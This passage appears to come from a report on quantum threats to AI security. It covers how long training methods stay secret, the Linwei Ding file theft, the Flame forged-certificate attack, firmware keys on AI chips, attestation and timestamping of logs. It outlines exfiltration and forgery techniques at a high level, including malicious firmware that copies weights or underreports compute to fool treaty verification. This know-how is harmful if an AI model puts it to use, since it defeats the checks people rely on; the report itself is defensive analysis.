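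Companies' own rules suggest that they expect their research insights to stay sensitive for only a short time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Business Insider reported the same month that DeepMind had stopped some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them. A company would be unlikely to pay for that unless it thought the knowledge was worth protecting for about that long. These periods probably understate how long the most important methods stay sensitive, since a company might never publish them.

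### Staff who change employers

People who change jobs take their knowledge with them, even if they take no files. California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trapit Bansal, who had helped create o1, moved from OpenAI to Meta in June 2025. The basic method had been public for five months by then, but Bansal would also have known about details and failures that DeepSeek's paper could not cover.

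SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's new employees were still there after two years, compared with 64% at Meta and figures in between at OpenAI and DeepMind. These rates imply that about 11–20% leave each year. If ten people know a secret and leave independently at those rates, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is 67–89%. Many people who leave will not join a rival, and others will keep quiet, but a method that hundreds of people use is unlikely to stay inside one company for long.

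### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took files from the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarizes the 2024 indictment, which alleges that he began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He allegedly copied text from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This got past the software that Google used to detect stolen data.

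During the same period, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, after it learned that he had presented his company to investors in China. The uploads had stopped more than six months earlier.

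Ding took more than 2,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. Ding's lawyers replied that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

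In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that he had meant to help the Chinese government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

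*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year. The State Department later sanctioned his business network while he appealed his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions list included five organisations (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

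The case is good evidence of how AI secrets get out. Ding broke no encryption and had permission to read the files. He also knew which documents mattered, as an eavesdropper would not. If a crude theft can go unnoticed for a year, a careful one could go unnoticed for much longer.

Ding's case is weaker evidence of how long the secrets kept their value. A November 2023 document about his company proposed replicating and upgrading Google's platform, so Ding apparently thought that files up to 18 months old were still useful. But nobody has shown that he built anything with them.

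### Are secrets leaking sooner?

Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on President Obama's review group on surveillance, argued in 2015 that secrets in general were getting out sooner. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a Just Security preview of a longer paper, he took the 25-year American classification period as the old standard and suggested that many important secrets might now last only months or a few years. Schneier (2015), under the same title, quotes the full paper's abstract, which makes the same argument about secrets meant to last 25 or 50 years.

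Swire gave three causes. Cheap computing and the internet let one person copy and publish huge numbers of files without a newspaper. Many of the technical staff that intelligence agencies rely on are contractors or sympathise with leakers. And agencies now spy by breaking into networks that ordinary people and companies also use, so more outsiders can discover an operation and have a reason to expose it.

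Later events fit the argument fairly well. In 2023, for instance, Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted classified American assessments online, some only weeks old. The first two causes also apply to AI companies, whose staff change jobs often and can copy files as easily as Ding did.

But Swire didn't measure a half-life. That would require a representative sample of secrets, including those that have never leaked, and no outsider has one. Famous leaks show only that some secrets get out quickly.

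Swire's half-life also measures how long a secret takes to leak, while the half-life for weights measures how fast they lose value. The cost-of-delay model showed that harvesting adds less risk when secrets leak faster. If half of 25-year diplomatic cables leak within 25 years, the chance that a CRQC exposes a given cable before it leaks is 60–70%. If half leak within five years, the chance falls to 19–30%.

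This reasoning works less well for personal records. Swire's main example is the 2015 theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22 million government employees and family members. The theft showed how early such records can leak, but the records stayed sensitive afterwards. If one government has stolen a person's medical history, other governments and criminals can still use it to do harm.

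### Why an insight can outlast the weights

Unlike a set of weights, a training method can stay useful after a better model comes out, because engineers can apply it to the next model. If a method cuts training costs by 20%, a rival that obtains it in two years can still save 20% on the models it trains then, unless the rival has already found the method or switched to an approach that makes it unnecessary.

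The saving may even grow. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied improvements in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed most of the improvement they could explain to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs increases with the amount of computing power. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so measured algorithmic progress depends heavily on public ideas and is weak evidence of how quickly secret ones spread.

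General progress still reduces the lead that a secret method provides. On the earlier estimate, the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, other improvements take about eight months to match a method that halves that requirement, and about 27 months to match one that cuts it tenfold. A rival that has made those other improvements would still benefit from adding the secret one, so the method can be worth stealing even after the owner's lead has ended.

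Knowledge of failed experiments may stay sensitive even longer. Releasing a model gives outsiders some idea of what worked but reveals little about what failed, and companies have few reasons to publish their failures. DeepSeek's R1 paper was an exception. It reported that two popular ideas had not worked well for the company: searching through a tree of possible solutions and grading each step of the model's reasoning. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on methods like these, so the paper could have saved them months of work.

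This knowledge is also expensive to acquire. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and other research, not the final training of released models. But knowledge of failures goes out of date too. An idea that failed on a small model might work on a larger one, so a rival that relied on a five-year-old record could miss a useful idea.

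### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that run their own experiments could shorten the time that both methods and failures stay sensitive. These systems can try many more ideas than human researchers, so two companies with similar systems are more likely to reach the same result at about the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in current cryptography. Reproducing a rival's small-scale failures would also become cheap, but failures that appear only in very large training runs would remain expensive to discover.

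However, AI systems that do research could give rivals more reason to intercept their logs. A researcher can take one good idea to a new employer, but can't remember thousands of small improvements that an AI system has found and logged, so fewer people might understand the full method. Even so, the contents of the logs would probably be obsolete long before a quantum computer could decrypt them, unless research stalled.

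### Estimated lifetimes

The table gives rough secrecy lifetimes and the chance, based on the survey curves, that a CRQC arrives within each one. The percentages exclude mathematical attacks.

| Information | How long it stays sensitive | Chance of a CRQC in time | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Not secret | None to lose | Strong |
| Licensed and expert-written data | 1–5 years | 0.4–22% | Weak: a few contracts and one benchmark |
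| Private conversations with chatbots | 10 years to a lifetime | 28% to over 99% | Moderate on what people reveal, weak on how long it matters |
| Health and genetic records | A lifetime or longer | Over 99% | Strong: laws, and the permanence of a genome |
| Personal details memorised in weights | As long as the details themselves | Same as for the details, but an attacker could extract only a small share | Moderate: several experiments, mostly on older models |
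| Training methods | 6 months to 2 years | 0.1–6.5% | Moderate: one well-dated case and companies' own rules |
| Records of failed experiments | 1–5 years | 0.4–22% | Weak: mostly reasoning |

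## Why forged signatures become a threat only when a quantum computer is running

Harvesting endangers a secret from the moment someone records it, but collecting data now doesn't help anyone forge a digital signature. AI companies and governments use these signatures to identify servers, approve software updates and vouch for records. Shor's algorithm would break today's RSA and elliptic-curve signatures as well as key exchange, but only once a quantum computer can run it.

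### What a forger needs

A signer reduces a file to a short number called a hash, then combines the hash with a private key. Suppose an RSA public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, which is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the file's hash.

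To sign a different file, with a hash of 5, a forger needs the private key. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out that the private key is 7, compute a signature of 14, and pass the check. Until someone can factor a full-sized key into its two primes, a forger can't produce a signature that passes.

An attacker can decrypt a stored message years after it was sent, but a forged signature works only if a person or machine checks it and accepts it. If a computer checked and installed a genuine software update in 2026, someone who computes the signing key in 2035 can't go back and change what it installed. Storing old signatures doesn't help the forger either, since computing the signing key requires only the public key, which is usually published anyway.

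Breaking the key that authenticated a recorded TLS 1.3 session doesn't decrypt the session, because the server used that key only for signing.

### The timing rule for signatures

Mosca's inequality says that recorded data are at risk if X + Y is greater than Z. A signature has no contents to keep secret, so X drops out. A signing key is endangered if anyone will still rely on it after Z, and the rule becomes

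Y > Z,

where Y is now the number of years until the last person or machine stops accepting signatures made with that key. A company that needs three years to replace its signatures is safe if Z is seven.

A forger can use an old signature method for as long as somebody accepts it, even after the issuer has switched to a new one. Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, give an example from web encryption. After researchers broke an old protocol called SSLv3 in 2014, many servers kept supporting it for old browsers, and attackers could force newer browsers to fall back to it.

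Z could also be the arrival of a mathematical attack that runs on ordinary processors. The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 might lead to such an attack, although nobody has said so publicly. According to Matishak and Martin, the methods that the NSA told operators to remove include some that developers widely use to sign software.

After Z, forgery can also expose new secrets. An attacker who can forge a server's signature can pose as that server, and a client will send its data to the attacker. Post-quantum key exchange doesn't prevent this, because the client would be running the exchange with the attacker, but it still protects recordings of earlier sessions.

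### A real forgery: the Flame malware

In May 2012, security researchers announced that they had found Flame, a spying program that could spread by posing as a Windows update. Windows accepted the fake update because of a forged certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation, in this case Microsoft.

The forgers exploited MD5, an old hash function. Since a signature covers only a file's hash, two files with the same hash can share a signature, and by then cryptographers knew how to construct such pairs for MD5. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how the forgers used a Microsoft service that issued certificates for software licensing and still signed MD5 hashes:

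1. They predicted the serial number and dates that the service would put on its next certificate, probably by requesting several in advance.
2. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One looked like an ordinary licensing certificate, and the other could approve software on every version of Windows.
3. They had the service sign the first, then copied the signature onto the second.

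The forgers never learned Microsoft's private key, which a quantum computer would reveal. They instead exploited a weakness in MD5 that had been known for years. Marc Stevens of CWI, a Dutch research institute, recounts that cryptographers found the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and that he and his colleagues used an improved attack to forge a certificate authority in 2008. Microsoft and several governments then told certificate authorities to stop using MD5 by 15 January 2009. Microsoft overlooked its own licensing service, and Flame's makers apparently carried out their forgery in February 2010.

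In terms of the rule, Z came no later than 2008, and Y lasted until 2012 for this one service. MD5 signatures checked in the 1990s caused no harm, because nobody could forge them then. The damage came from continuing to trust MD5 after forgery became possible.

Flame's makers also used an unpublished version of the attack. Stevens thought they might have been developing it before his own team released its code in June 2009. Flame's forgery went unnoticed for more than two years. The public may therefore learn the true value of Z late, or only after somebody finds a forgery.

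To spread Flame through Windows Update, the attacker had to forge a certificate and also intercept the connection between the victim and the update service, according to Mike Reavey, a Microsoft security director quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Forgers need some way to deliver what they have signed, and a well-guarded network can make that difficult.

Six days after the discovery became public, Microsoft announced a Windows update that cancelled every certificate in the licensing family. The update worked because Microsoft could change which keys Windows trusts, but the trusted keys on some devices can't be changed.

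### Keys that nobody can change

When a modern chip starts up, it runs a small program that the manufacturer permanently built into it. The program checks the signature on the firmware, the chip's basic software, before letting it run. The public key for this check, or a hash of the key, is also permanent, so an intruder can't substitute another key, but the manufacturer can't replace a broken one either.

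Kobeissi's 2025 lecture slides, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, originally described broken signatures as a "recoverable disaster". When Kobeissi shared them on a cryptographers' mailing list, Ivan Mclean objected that this was true only of software. Cheap chips with permanent keys sit inside aircraft, satellites and industrial equipment that owners keep for decades. Kobeissi agreed and revised the slides.

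Mike Ounsworth suggested the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for the problem. Another participant, Uri Blumenthal, doubted that anyone in 2035 would install firmware with a forged signature from 2025. Ounsworth replied that his passport was valid for ten years and that he had customers with satellites in orbit. Ounsworth's case is stronger, because the chip will accept new firmware signed with the old key, so the forger doesn't need to pass off an old file. In October 2026 the NSA listed "trust now, exploit later" as a quantum threat alongside harvesting.

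For long-lived equipment, deciding on signatures is as urgent as deciding on encryption, even though nobody can yet forge signatures with a quantum computer. Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux (2024), in *Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, made the same exception for devices expected to last a decade or more.

#### An AI chip sold in 2027

Suppose a data centre buys an AI chip in January 2027 and uses it for ten years. The chip checks its firmware with an elliptic-curve key that nobody can change. If a CRQC arrives in January 2034, then Z = 7 and Y = 10, so the chip will accept forged firmware for its last three years. If the manufacturer sells the same model until the end of 2029, the last chips sold, if also used for ten years, will accept forgeries for almost six years.

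The attacker would probably need to break only one key, because manufacturers commonly sign the firmware for every chip of a model with the same key. Even a quantum computer that took a month per key would be fast enough. By contrast, an eavesdropper might need to break thousands of key exchanges to read one company's email.

The attacker would then have to get the firmware onto the chips, perhaps through a hacked management system or a bribed technician. Malicious firmware might copy model weights as the chip loads them. If the chip's records were used to help verify an agreement limiting AI training, the firmware could also underreport how much computing the chip had done.

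The manufacturer could fix part of the problem by issuing firmware that refuses any replacement without a post-quantum signature. But the permanent start-up program would still check only the old signature, so an attacker who could write directly to the chip's memory would get past the new rule. The owner could restrict access to the machines or retire them early, which is expensive for thousands of chips.

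The problem is easy to avoid at the design stage. Schmieg and colleagues recommend SLH-DSA, a signature method whose security depends only on hash functions. Its public key is 32 bytes, the same size as an elliptic-curve key. Its signature is 7,856 bytes instead of 64, but that adds little to several megabytes of firmware. In the discussion of Kobeissi's slides, an engineer at Crypto4A, which makes devices for storing keys, said its products had checked both a hash-based and an elliptic-curve signature since the first one, seven years earlier.

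Chips take years to develop, so it is too late to change the design of one that goes on sale in January 2027, and the next few models may already have the same weakness. Buyers can still ask about it. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection may "require costly hardware replacement". Otto reports that the agency has told operators to identify the equipment they can't patch and decide how to deal with it.

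The next table applies the timing rule to several items, all starting in January 2027. The last column gives the chance that a CRQC arrives while someone still relies on the key, based on the survey curves used earlier.

| What relies on an elliptic-curve key | Y | If Z = 7 | Chance of a CRQC in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server certificates, replaced within 3 years | 3 years | Safe | 3–11% |
| AI chip used for 5 years | 5 years | Safe | 8–22% |
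| AI chip used for 10 years | 10 years | Forgeable for 3 years | 28–49% |
| The same chip, sold at the end of 2029 | 13 years | Forgeable for 6 years | 42–62% |
| Signed log needed as evidence for 15 years | 15 years | Forgeable for 8 years | 51–70% |

Data centres may replace most AI chips after about five years, which would make the ten-year example pessimistic. But old chips are often resold, and a country that wanted to cheat on an agreement might keep them running.

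#### Chips that vouch for their software

Some processors can sign a report on which program they are running, so that a remote party can decide whether to trust them. This is called attestation. A company that runs its model in another firm's data centre might release the key to the encrypted weights only after receiving such a report. An attacker who could forge the report after Z might obtain the key, and with it a current model that still has its full value.

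Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, wrote in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* in April 2026 that none of the keys behind Intel's and AMD's attestation systems were post-quantum. Valsorda had heard of no progress in replacing them and thought replacements might not be ready in time. An attestation checked in 2026 remains a good reason for having released the weights then, but designing a system for the 2030s around the same keys would be risky.

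### Backdated documents

The signer chooses the date written in a signed file, so it doesn't prove when the file was signed. Once someone can compute an old private key, they can use it to sign a new file and date it 2027. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from a16z crypto, points out that a signature can't be a quantum forgery if we know it existed before the quantum computer did, but that is hard to prove.

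GnuPG is a program for encrypting and signing email. In *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, part of an April 2026 discussion among the program's users, Bohm (2026) raised the possibility of a forged contract that appears to be 25 years old. Hansen (2026) replied that this was "not a serious threat". A lawyer would point out that nothing else from the period mentioned the contract, ask to examine the other side's computers, and remind the court that anyone could now forge the signature.

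Hansen is probably right about contracts. Contracts leave traces in emails, payments and people's memories, and courts dealt with forged paper long before computers. Some AI records have much less supporting evidence. A model provenance record, which states who trained a model and on what data, may be the only evidence of where the model came from. And when two countries keep signed logs to show that they are obeying an AI agreement, neither can get a court order to search the other's computers.

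Hansen's argument can also be used to discredit genuine documents. Suppose a country's signed logs from 2030 show that it secretly trained a forbidden model, and inspectors find them in 2036. If a CRQC exists by then, the country can say that its rival forged the logs. Such denials could damage an agreement that depends on old evidence more than actual forgeries would, because a country could disown its records without anyone forging anything.

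#### Trusted timestamps

The remedy predates the current concern about quantum computers. Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann (2016) describe it in *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection*. The owner of a document sends it, or its hash, to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. Before that signature becomes forgeable, the owner gets a second timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers both the document and the first timestamp.

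Here is how this might protect a chip's log:

1. In 2027 the chip signs the log with an elliptic-curve key.
2. In 2030 an authority timestamps the log and its signature, using a hash-based method.
3. In 2034 a CRQC arrives, and anyone who controls it can forge the chip's signature.
4. In 2040 an inspector checks the timestamp, which is still secure, and sees that the signature already existed in 2030, when nobody could have forged it.

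A timestamp from 2035 would not prove that the log is genuine, because a forger could have made it in 2034. The second step must happen before Z, and if a government builds a quantum computer in secret, nobody else will know when that deadline has passed. Obtaining a post-quantum timestamp when the log is made is therefore safer than waiting for news of a machine.

Large archives can do this efficiently. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) sets out an internet standard that groups documents in a hash tree. The archive hashes every document, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. A single timestamp on that hash covers every document. An archive of 1,048,576 log entries needs 20 rounds of pairing, so an inspector can check any one entry with 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

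If the signature method weakens, the archive only has to put new timestamps on its old ones. If the hash function weakens, it has to reread and rehash every document, which takes much longer. Quantum computers mainly threaten the signatures, so the quicker renewal should usually be enough. Schrock (2026), in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)*, proposes the same approach for records of who authorised a high-risk action, which some regulations require companies to keep for five or six years. The proposal is an individual draft, not an agreed standard, and Schrock's company develops the system.

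All of this depends on the authority telling the truth about the time. Two rival governments might not trust any single authority, but each could choose its own authority and require both timestamps. They could also publish the final hash where many people will see and keep it, such as in a newspaper. A published hash has no signing key for a quantum computer to break. *Post-Quantum Secure Time-Stamping* (Rebane, 2018) notes that the methods behind keyless timestamps had shown no serious weakness against quantum computers.

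A timestamp shows that a log existed on a certain date, but not that it was accurate. A country that falsified its logs in 2027 could still have them timestamped.

### Which to replace first

For years, most cryptographers wanted organisations to replace key exchange first and signatures later, and the US government's deadlines still follow that sequence. The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires agencies to move some federal systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. These deadlines cover systems that the government considers especially valuable and those where a breach could do severe harm. The order sets no deadline for other federal systems. The 2035 date in some news reports matches guidance that NIST issued in 2024.

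National security systems have a separate timetable. New purchases fall under the 2027 rule, and the NSA says agencies have until 2030 to phase out older systems that can't support quantum-resistant methods.

#### The case for encryption first

The main argument for this order is that recordings are already at risk and signatures aren't. Hurrying to replace signatures also has drawbacks. According to a16z crypto, ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures about 40 to 70 times as large as elliptic-curve ones. It is also harder to program safely, so a rushed replacement could introduce flaws that ordinary hackers can exploit at once. Some candidate post-quantum methods proved weak even against ordinary computers, including a signature method called Rainbow, which researchers broke well into the standards competition.

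The firm invests in blockchain companies, for which changing signatures is especially awkward. When it published this argument, before the lower estimates of spring 2026, it called a CRQC in the 2020s "highly unlikely". But the July 2026 attack on HAWK, a candidate signature method, supports its concern about immature methods.

Ryan wrote in December 2026 that few protocols yet used post-quantum signatures because engineers had seen key exchange as more urgent, although some systems had begun signing software and certificates with ML-DSA. Most organisations followed the usual advice to put key exchange first, so much of the work on signatures remains.

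#### The case for signatures now

Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, published in March 2026, set a 2029 target for the company's migration. Google also said it would now prioritize authentication, which relies on signatures, and recommended that other engineering teams do the same. It still described forged signatures as a future threat, but reasoned that the replacement has to be finished before a CRQC exists.

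In April, Cloudflare (2026) adopted the same target and explained the change of emphasis. Post-quantum signatures add effort but no security while a CRQC is far away. When one is close, "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic". This is because an attacker could get into a system through a single overlooked login key, or use a forged update to run their software on every machine that installs it.

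Signatures also take longer to replace. Two computers can agree to use a new key exchange without involving anyone else. Goldberg and Voci, writing for Cloudflare, say that browser and server makers, the authorities that issue certificates, and the operators of the public logs that record them all have to coordinate before a browser can rely on a post-quantum certificate. Organisations then have to switch off the old methods and change any passwords those methods protected. Cloudflare expects the whole process to take years.

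Valsorda had been drafting an article that recommended replacing key exchange immediately and taking more time over signatures. He abandoned it after the new estimates, because a 2029 deadline left no time to redesign protocols around larger signatures. He argued that engineers should ask whether they are sure no CRQC will exist in 2030.

He also advised against combining ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature. Google's engineers had recommended such combinations in 2024, but Valsorda thinks they would now waste time. Relying on ML-DSA alone is less risky than relying on ML-KEM alone. Both use structured lattices, so Anthropic's November attack raises similar long-term doubts about both, but breaking ML-DSA in 2040 wouldn't let anyone decrypt data from 2030. Users could switch to another signature scheme, but permanent keys in hardware can't be replaced, which is another reason to use hash-based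 signatures there.

#### What the choice depends on

The two sides mostly agree on how the attacks work. They disagree about how soon a CRQC might arrive and how long signatures will take to replace. Suppose an organisation needs two years to replace its key exchange and five to replace its signatures, and that model weights must stay secret for one year after it sends them. These are the latest dates on which it could start and still finish in time:

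| What it is replacing | CRQC in January 2034 | CRQC in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange for 25-year diplomatic cables | January 2007 | January 2003 |
| Key exchange for model weights | January 2031 | January 2027 |
| Signatures | January 2029 | January 2025 |

A foreign ministry is clearly right to replace its encryption before its signatures. It is already about 20 years late with encryption, and each month of delay adds cables that it can never protect if someone has recorded them. Delaying new signatures does no harm until a quantum computer is running, and even then the ministry can limit the damage by refusing to accept the old keys.

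The usual order makes much less sense for a company that mainly wants to protect its weights. Weights lose their value so quickly that X hardly matters, and the two rules give almost the same finishing date. If signatures take longer to replace, the company has to start on them first. It also has more to lose from a forgery, which could give an attacker this year's model, than from a recording that yields an old one.

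Whether an attacker forges signatures or decrypts recordings would depend partly on how fast the quantum computer is. Cloudflare expects the owner of a slow, expensive one to use it on long-lived keys, such as those that approve software, because breaking one gives lasting access. The owner of a fast one might prefer to decrypt recordings rather than forge signatures, because a forgery can be discovered, while decryption leaves no trace on the victim's network. A government that wanted to keep its quantum computer secret would have the same reason for restraint as the Americans had with Venona.
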